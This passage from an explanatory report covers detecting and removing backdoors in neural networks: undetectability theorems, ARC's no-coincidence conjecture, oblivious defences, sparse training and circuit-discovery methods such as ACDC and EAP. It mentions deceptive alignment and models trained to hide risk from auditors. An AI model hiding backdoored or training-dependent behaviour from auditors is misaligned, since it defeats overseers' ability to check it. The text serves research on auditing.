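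When ε is smaller, the defender can try to relearn the honest function. They run the function they were given on a batch of random inputs and use the results to predict the output on the suspect input. The batch is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with new batches and flags the suspect input if most predictions disagree with the given function's actual output. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in 10 million, batches of about 2 million inputs are enough for the defender to win about 99.8% of the time.

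Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in this game, because a function that changes its behaviour on very few inputs is unusual for its class. But the VC dimension of a ReLU network can be at least as large as its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the guarantee may cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

The prediction method in this proof also takes exponential time. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find a good approximation to any function in it. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defence, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions. Some classes that have an efficient defence aren't efficiently learnable.

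| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficient defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Any class with a fast learning algorithm | yes | yes |
| A large collection of random functions | no | yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | unknown | yes |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | no, under a cryptographic assumption | unknown |
| All circuits of polynomial size | no, under cryptographic assumptions | no, under cryptographic assumptions |

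Random functions are easy to defend because any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so no f* is close enough to f for the attacker to use. For logic circuits of polynomial size, a defender with unlimited time could detect a change on a single input out of 2ⁿ, but no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so no efficient defence works for all networks either.

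### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2ᵏ reaches any given leaf k questions deep. The defender runs the tree once, on the suspect input, and flags the input if its leaf is too deep.

Suppose the honest tree has 1,000 leaves, the attacker can change at most one input in 2⁶⁰, and the defender flags any leaf at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf in the honest tree with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million, so false alarms are rare.

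Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the honest tree and depth b in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both, which is at least one input in 2^(a+b). To stay within the limit, the attacker needs a + b to be at least 60. Since the trigger is random, a is almost certainly below 30, in which case b must be above 30 and the defender flags the trigger.

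Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output instead of relearning the function. It is also much faster than relearning, which requires many examples.

Mechanistic defences are harder to design for other functions. Searching a logical formula for parts that receive an unusual combination of values can fail. Christiano and colleagues give a backdoored formula in which every part receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. An equivalent formula has a part that is active on only a tiny fraction of inputs, so a defender might need to rewrite the formula before searching it.

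Some researchers study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it seems to be in training but not otherwise. Nobody plants the behaviour in that case, and relearning the model may not help, because a similar learning process caused the problem. A method that spots how the model decides whether it is in training might work better, but researchers have few examples of such mechanistic defences so far.

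### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

Mechanistic defences depend on the network having some structure that explains its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise version of this idea. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect there to be an explanation.

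The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If a random circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the possible bit strings, each of these inputs has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is roughly

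(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. On average 1,024 of them would do so, and the probability that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have this property, but for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

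ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice about it. The program would accept every circuit with the property when given the right advice for that circuit, but it would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Whether an input breaks the property then depends only on its last 2n bits. There are 2ⁿ ways to set these bits so that they end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. On average one of them does, and there is about a 37% chance that none does, in which case the circuit has the property. ARC thinks pointing out the unchanged bits should be enough for the program to accept, although most circuits of this kind don't have the property. If the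 conjecture required the program to reject all circuits without the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

If true, the conjecture would support ARC's view that trained networks can be explained, since their low error rates are also extremely unlikely to arise by chance. It wouldn't provide a way to find the explanations, and a dishonest builder who knew an explanation could keep it secret. People might also be unable to understand the explanations. ARC hopes that programs could use them to flag outputs that a network produces in an unusual way, which might reveal a backdoor.

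ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction. But the conjecture could also be false because of a flaw in how ARC stated it.

The conjecture is still open. A 2025 follow-up, *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a version in which the checking program makes far fewer mistaken acceptances but might take much longer to run. The paper leans toward the conjecture being false, but notes that disproving it would also prove that P is not equal to NP. ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

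Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on trying to beat sampling. In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve ARC's methods for random networks. ARC's long-term plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate would have to stay accurate during this training, which could otherwise teach the model to hide the risk instead of reducing it. Success on random networks is weak evidence that the methods would work on networks that someone has designed to mislead an auditor.

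### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor may be able to stop a backdoor from working without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses ideas related to random self-reducibility, the property that the correct answer for one input can be calculated from the answers for random inputs.

Suppose a model should multiply a number by a fixed secret constant and give the remainder after division by 101. The constant is 3, so the right answer for 7 is 21, but the builder has made the model give a wrong answer for 7. The auditor picks a random number, say 40, adds it to 7, and asks the model about 47 and 40 instead. The model answers 40 and 19, and the difference is 21. Each question on its own is random, so the builder can't steer the auditor toward inputs the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, this method is wrong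 at most 2% of the time, and the auditor can reduce the error further by repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

The auditor can use this method without the model's weights and without ever finding out whether there was a backdoor. But it relies on a known pattern in the correct answers, and Goldwasser and colleagues' efficient defences cover only certain mathematical functions, such as those that are almost linear. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for most of what a language model does.

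More general methods give weaker guarantees. An auditor could train the model a little further to try to disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that some backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise triggers that consist of small changes, but the auditor has to know roughly how large the changes are, and a builder who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

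### Checking how the model was trained

Even trusted test data will probably not contain a rare trigger, so access to the whole training process is more useful to an auditor. A builder could use methods related to interactive proofs to prove that they ran an agreed training program on agreed data.

Even this may not be enough, because training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. Some of the 2022 undetectability results hold even if the builder follows the agreed procedure exactly, controls only the random numbers, and later reveals them. The auditor therefore needs to know that the numbers were really random, and a record of them can't show that. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply the numbers, that the builder could prove they were drawn fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

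Proving that training was done correctly takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The client must also be able to specify the training procedure, which is much harder if the client is paying the builder for expertise as well as computing power.

The auditor could instead retrain the model using their own random numbers. If the data and code are clean, the new model won't contain anything the builder planted, and the client can use it in place of the original. Comparing the two models is a less reliable way to detect a backdoor, because honestly trained models also disagree on some inputs. Retraining may reproduce a hidden behaviour that comes from the data or, as in deceptive alignment, from the training process.

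### The cryptographic assumptions

The 2022 results depend on several assumptions. The result for an auditor who can only query the model requires a secure digital signature scheme. The results for an auditor who has the weights cover only two simple types of model. One assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assumes that it is hard to find a large clique hidden in a random graph. If one of these assumptions is false, the proofs that depend on it fail, but an auditor would still need to find a detection method that works.

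Christiano and colleagues' negative result for circuits assumes one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to rewrite programs so that if two programs behave identically, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart.

Recent discoveries by AI systems have raised doubts about some cryptography, but not about the unstructured lattices that the backdoor result relies on. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the current US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic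 found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the case that they are secure. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also says that the research doesn't weaken systems based on unstructured lattices.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithms, but said that the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. The result for auditors who can only query a model needs just one secure signature scheme, and the post-quantum standards include some. Indistinguishability obfuscation may be more at risk, because the best-known way to build it relies partly on elliptic curves, which the post-quantum standards avoid.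 The companies didn't say whether the weaknesses involve elliptic curves.

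## Do the worst-case theorems describe the models that people train?

The hardness theorems about audits also rest on unproved assumptions, though not the same ones as cryptography. In October 2026 AI models refuted one of the best known, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but most theorems about circuits don't depend on it. A more serious doubt is whether the hard networks in the proofs resemble the ones people train.

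### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

NP-hardness is evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but as Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh note in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, it doesn't show how much longer the problem takes. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, addresses this with an assumption about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three conditions. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. A stronger version, SETH, adds that for long enough clauses, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

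Models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

up to polynomial factors. As n grows, log log n / √log n tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c. This refutes ETH, and SETH falls with it because SETH implies ETH. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. Both companies published computer-checked proofs. Simpler proofs followed, including one of 18 pages by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

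Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe one of OpenAI's methods as turning a dial, T, that gradually rewrites the formula. In the formula behind the three-input network, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), both clauses contain x₁, so an algorithm can't count their solutions separately. The method replaces x₁ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₁ + Tx₃. It then writes each clause as a polynomial, as in an interactive proof, multiplies the two polynomials, and adds up the results for all eight assignments, which gives 4 + 2T.

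At T = 1, the second clause becomes "not x₃ or x₃", which no longer mentions x₁. The first clause has three solutions and the second has two, so the total is 3 × 2 = 6. If the algorithm also finds that the slope is 2, it can subtract 2 from 6 to get the value at T = 0, which is 4, the number of solutions of the original formula.

In a large formula, the total is a more complicated curve, and the algorithm needs its value and rates of change at many settings of T. The variables also never separate completely. The saving over exhaustive search is therefore small and grows very slowly with the size of the formula.

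The improvement over exhaustive search is so small that the algorithms are useless for actual audits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the OpenAI algorithm with the running time above is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has nearly 40,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The running time that OpenAI's proof guarantees beats exhaustive search only on even larger inputs. Dias and Lima find that, when the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, it does so only if the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

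Anthropic's algorithm has lower thresholds. Majdoddin (2026) improved it in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the improved version beats the best older algorithms at about 2^420 clauses. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin argues that no algorithm with the same kind of recursive structure can beat them below about 2^6000 variables, however much anyone improves the details.

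### Which audit theorems relied on ETH?

The proofs that circuit queries are NP-hard, Σ₂ᵖ-complete or #P-hard are reductions, which hold whether or not ETH is true. Their implications for running times depend on other assumptions, mainly that P differs from NP, which is unproven. The table lists some claims about audits and the assumption behind each.

| Claim | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
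|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest sufficient circuit in every network | P ≠ NP | none |
| No polynomial-time algorithm counts the sufficient circuits in every network | P ≠ NP | none |
| No efficient method translates the search for a globally sufficient circuit into SAT | NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ | none |
| Finding a sufficient circuit stays hard even if the circuit is small and the network is shallow | Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable | the assumption loses one of its main supports |
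| Finding a circuit that encodes a clique of k nodes in a graph of n nodes takes at least n^(ck) steps | ETH | the claim loses its support |
| Finding the fewest changes to n input features that flip a decision takes at least 2^(cn) steps | ETH | the claim loses its support |

The last two claims may still be true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT, and translating another problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger. His example is the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps because the translation adds too many variables.

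Questions about networks have the same difficulty. Suppose a network has 300 binary inputs and a million connections. An auditor can find the fewest input changes that flip a decision by trying all 2³⁰⁰ inputs. A straightforward translation into 3-SAT must encode every addition in the network, which takes at least a million variables. Even if the constant hidden in the new running time were 1, the algorithm would need about 2^700,000 steps.

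A much smaller increase in the number of variables can also cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms give subexponential methods for some other problems, including Vertex Cover. But if the solution also has to be connected, the natural translation uses about n log n variables instead of n, and the extra factor of log n removes the advantage.

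Theorists have begun to rebuild the old lower bounds on weaker assumptions. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. They show that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or in 2^(n^a) steps for any other a below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this. Under this hypothesis, the minimum for the last claim in the table becomes 2^(n^0.99) instead of 2^(cn). For 1,000 input features, n^0.99 is about 933, so the worst case would still take far too many steps to solve.

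### What remains of fixed-parameter hardness

Adolfi and colleagues' W[1]-hardness results matter to auditors only if Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable, an assumption that theorists write as FPT ≠ W[1]. The limits on approximating ablation, clamping and patching sets depend on the same assumption.

*On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP. Refuting ETH would therefore remove an argument for FPT ≠ W[1] without showing that FPT ≠ W[1] is false.

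Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that one version of ETH is equivalent to the claim that not every problem in the class M[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. The new algorithms refute that version, so every problem in M[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. M[1] lies inside W[1], but nobody has shown that they are equal. If they were, Clique would be fixed-parameter tractable, and W[1]-hardness would no longer be evidence that a problem is difficult.

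There are still independent reasons to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. One comes from the problem of deciding whether a program that can choose among many options at each step can halt within k steps. This problem is exactly as hard as Clique in the parameterized sense. *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* lists the assumption that this problem is not fixed-parameter tractable as an alternative starting point to ETH. The assumption is plausible because the program can be arbitrary, so it is hard to see what an algorithm could do except follow the possible choices.

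The claim in the table about n^(ck) steps needs a stronger assumption. Molter reports that Szeider has proposed one, which concerns a graph whose nodes form k rows of k. The problem is to choose one node from each row so that all the chosen nodes are joined to one another. There are k^k ways to choose, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm can reduce the exponent of the running time by more than a constant factor. If the hypothesis is true, the n^(ck) bound holds for Clique and FPT ≠ W[1]. Nobody has found a translation of the problem into 3-SAT that is compact enough for the new algorithms to refute the hypothesis.

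### Do trained networks have structure that makes them easier?

Even if all these assumptions are true, the theorems describe the hardest networks of each size, and trained networks might be much easier. SAT, the standard example, is NP-complete, but engineers who check chip designs and software routinely solve formulas with millions of variables because those formulas have structure that solvers can exploit. Dias and Lima illustrate one kind of structure. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both groups, an algorithm can count the solutions by trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

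Trained networks might similarly be easier to audit than the worst case if training puts different tasks in parts of the network that interact only a little, or produces many redundant circuits for the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this because circuit-finding methods have been unreliable in experiments. Different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour. The circuits may be unfaithful or fail to have the expected effects when auditors intervene on them, and the quality of results varies widely between tasks and between settings of the same method.

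This evidence is suggestive, but a poor heuristic can do badly even on an easy problem. Circuit-finding methods may disagree because they ablate components in different ways and so solve different problems. Nobody knows the size of the smallest circuit in a large model, so nobody can measure how much larger the circuits found by heuristics are. In some of Hadad and colleagues' small image classifiers, a simple search did find the smallest circuit.

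Adolfi and colleagues also argue that complexity theory limits how well any heuristic can do on hard problems. Unless P equals NP, a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem can't keep its number of mistakes below a fixed power of the input's length. But a heuristic can still be very accurate within this limit. There are about 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits, so a heuristic that failed on 10¹⁸ of them would be wrong on only one in a trillion.

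### What average-case theory can add

Average-case theory studies how hard a problem is on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. One of its main assumptions, the planted clique hypothesis, concerns a random graph on n nodes in which each pair has an edge with probability 1/2. Adding every missing edge among k chosen nodes hides a clique in the graph. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the clique when k is much smaller than √n, and the hypothesis is that no such method exists. *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (2020) names the hypothesis alongside ETH as one of the bold assumptions behind recent progress in complexity theory.

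The recipe that converts a graph into a network extends this hypothesis to audits. In a random graph of 10,000 nodes, the largest clique usually has about 20 nodes. Hiding a clique of 40 nodes in the graph produces a network with about 25 million units and a sufficient circuit of only 822 units. If the hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time method can reliably find such circuits as the graphs grow, even though the networks are typical of their distribution.

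Nobody can yet describe trained networks precisely enough to prove similar theorems about them. Random instances are a poor substitute because they can be harder or easier than real ones. Solvers can handle many industrial formulas that are far larger than the random 3-SAT formulas they fail on, when those random formulas have about 4.26 clauses per variable. By contrast, the Alignment Research Center's methods for estimating rare outputs have worked much better on networks with random weights than on trained ones.

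### Training networks to have simpler circuits

Developers can build helpful structure into a model without first finding out whether ordinary training produces it. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

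Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code, then studied 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

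The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary in the full model as well as sufficient by themselves.

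Another circuit decides whether a list in the code is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did make mistakes on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation therefore predicted a failure on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on the original inputs.

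The 16-fold difference is uncertain because the pruning program is a heuristic and may not find the smallest circuit in either kind of model. If it works less well on dense models, part of the difference comes from the search method. The tasks are also very simple. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, and those circuits looked simple from the start.

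### Does sparsity avoid the hardness theorems?

A network can have few nonzero weights and still be hard to audit. The network built from a graph of 10,000 nodes has about 1 nonzero weight for every 3,300 possible connections between neighbouring layers, so it is sparser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. But its output unit takes input from all 25 million edge units, so the circuit can use edges from anywhere in the graph.

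A limit on the number of connections into each unit would help more, much as a limit on each variable's neighbours makes sparse causal graphs easier to learn. A unit can affect the output only through a chain of connections inside the circuit, so an auditor can build every useful candidate by working backwards from the output. If no unit has more than d incoming connections, there are at most about (2.72d)ᵘ candidates with u units, however large the network is. The local search for a sufficient circuit is then fixed-parameter tractable in d and u together.

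In the circuit for closing strings, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, or about 10 each. With 10 connections per unit (d = 10) and 12 units in the circuit (u = 12), the limit is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ candidates, compared with about 2 × 10⁶³ ways to choose 12 units from a million. Checking the smaller number would still take about five years at a billion candidates a second, so auditors would need heuristics. But adding units to the network would no longer make the search longer.

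Gao and colleagues' training method limits the share of nonzero weights in each matrix, not the number of connections into each unit, so a few units could still have many connections. Even with a strict limit per unit, an auditor who wants a global guarantee would still have to check a circuit on every possible input.

### The cost of sparsity and the limits of scale

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. But when Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights and kept the number of nonzero ones fixed, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret.

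However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. The training program also still stores and updates information about the zero weights, so having few nonzero weights saves nothing during training. The researchers call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that scaling is still difficult and that this method needs substantially more compute than ordinary training.

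Later researchers have applied the method to larger but less sparse models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models that predict steps in computer-checked proofs and have about 416 million weights. In the sparsest of them, only 10% of the weights, about 42 million, are nonzero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the nonzero weights individually in sparse models, but not in dense ones. This could help an auditor who has no particular behaviour in mind, although one weight may play different roles in different circuits.

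Limiting the number of active neurons may require fewer resources than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each perceptron layer active at a time. They looked for circuits behind 15 predictions. For 14 of these, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep the probability of the predicted word at 95% or more of its original value, and the median was 12. In their models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without making predictions worse would require layers only about 2.3 times as wide. But these circuits keep all the attention heads and their sizes include only neurons, so the sizes aren't comparable with those in weight-sparse models. Nobody has shown that the same trade-off holds for large models.

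Both approaches require a new model, but an auditor usually has to examine one that already exists. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. The training encourages a mix of layers from the two models to make the same predictions as the dense model. The results are preliminary, and an auditor who relied on the sparse model would still have to check that it works the same way as the dense one.

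## How do auditors get useful answers anyway?

Auditors usually can't change the model they are given, but they can choose which questions to ask about it. Common methods replace a hard question with an easier one. Most look for a reasonably small circuit, rather than the smallest, that works on a set of prompts, and none covers every input.

### Pruning one connection at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that researchers had been following by hand. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a way to score it. They then divided the network into parts and patched these one by one to see which they could remove.

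The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each component, it takes each incoming connection in turn and replaces its value with the value from a "corrupted" prompt, one that doesn't call for the behaviour. If this moves the model's output probabilities further from the original by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

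One task was to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its attention heads and perceptron layers. ACDC kept 68 of them for this task, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC tests each connection once, so it needs about 32,000 tests instead of one for each of the 2^32,000 subsets. But the circuit it finds isn't guaranteed to be the smallest. Like the search for a quasi-minimal circuit, ACDC tries removing connections in only one order, and Conmy and colleagues found a case where changing the order changed the result.

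The threshold also limits the change from each removal, but not the total change. If τ is 0.001, 30,000 removals could add up to a change of 30, which would destroy the behaviour. The auditor therefore has to test the finished circuit as a whole.

The choice of replacement values also affects the results. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

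### Estimating every effect at once

Even one run per connection is expensive in a large model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects together. It uses the approximation

L(patched) ≈ L(original) + (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e,

where L is the score for the behaviour, e is a connection's value on the original prompt, and e′ is its value on the corrupted one. The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes as e changes. Two forward passes through the model give the values e and e′ for every connection, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The auditor then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

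Suppose a model has 100,000 connections and the auditor uses 1,000 pairs of prompts. Exact patching takes 100 million runs, while EAP takes 3,000 passes. At 100 passes a second, that is about 12 days against 30 seconds. (Syed and colleagues say that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. But ACDC tests each connection once, so the growth is at most quadratic.)

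The formula assumes the network is linear near the original value, so its predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose L = ReLU(e − 1), and e is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The gradient at 2 is 1, so the formula predicts that L will fall by 2, but it falls by only 1. If the two prompts swap roles, the gradient is zero and the formula predicts no effect, but L rises by 1.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects in a small model (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. EAP still recovered circuits previously found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP first to discard most connections, then running ACDC on the rest.

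EAP-IG, the variant with integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the distance from 2 to 0 and 0 for the other half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct fall of 1. Using five points takes roughly five times as many passes. But both versions estimate the effect of each connection separately, so they can miss components that can replace one another.

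### Searching a replacement network

Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs in 2025. To build one, an auditor works with features instead of the model's own neurons. The auditor replaces the perceptron layers with transcoders and holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for one prompt. Each feature's direct contribution to a later feature's input is then its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 add 0.6 to the later feature's input. The auditor then traces the largest contributions back from the output to get a graph that a person can read.

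This avoids a search over combinations of neurons, but the graph covers only one prompt and describes the replacement network rather than the original model. The certified bounds that Ladner and Althoff calculated allow large differences between a replacement and the original, so the auditor still has to check the important steps by intervening on the original model.

### Testing a guess instead of searching

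An auditor who already suspects a particular mechanism can test it directly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of a model that adds two-digit numbers. The guess is that the model carries the one. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry, while adding 30 + 47 does not. The auditor can take the features thought to store the carry and copy their values from the second sum into the first. If the guess is right, the model should then answer 32 instead of 42.

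The auditor still has to find where the model stores the carry. The best method in the benchmark, distributed alignment search, trains a linear mapping to make such tests succeed. With this method, the proposed carry variable passed 65% of tests in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B. For multiple-choice science questions, a variable for the position of the correct answer passed 84% and 88%, respectively. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

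A low score is hard to interpret, because the model may add in some other way or the training may have missed the right features. A high score supports the guessed mechanism but doesn't show that it is the only one that fits. An auditor also can't test a mechanism nobody has thought of, which is a serious limitation when the concern is that the model has an unknown objective.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear mappings substantially improved scores in a competition based on the benchmark. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes these gains ambiguous, since a sufficiently flexible mapping can itself carry out the algorithm. The benchmark partly guards against this. For example, in the task about who receives a gift, the private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the training data.

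### How well do circuit searches do?

Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for finding circuits. They score a circuit C by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the network prefers the correct answer, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A circuit that behaves like the full network has f = 1. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

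The last column of the table uses a different test, on a model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better and random guessing gets about 0.5.

| Method | Distance: GPT-2, names task | Distance: Qwen 2.5, names task | Distance: Llama 3.1, hard science questions | Finding a known circuit |
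|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The gradient methods do far better than chance, and averaging over inputs gives the best results overall. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models. It also did badly on Qwen, perhaps because Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples. Like the gradient methods, it tests each connection separately.

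A later paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), uses integer programming to look for the best combination of connections, instead of greedily taking those with the highest scores. It also drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. These changes improved the results in almost every case tested, but integer programming required so much computation that the researchers had to leave out some models and tasks.

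The ranking of methods also depends on what the auditor wants from a circuit. The benchmark's second score is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly than the model does. Arad and colleagues report that combining several methods did best on this score. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a method that accounts for interactions between components and compares it with one called MAttr on twelve model-task pairs. MAttr did better on the second score, but the new method's circuits were closer to the model's own behaviour, with an average distance of about 0.24 compared with about 0.92 for MAttr. Distance is the better measure for an auditor who wants to explain what the model actually does, including its mistakes.

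### Circuits that change with the measurement

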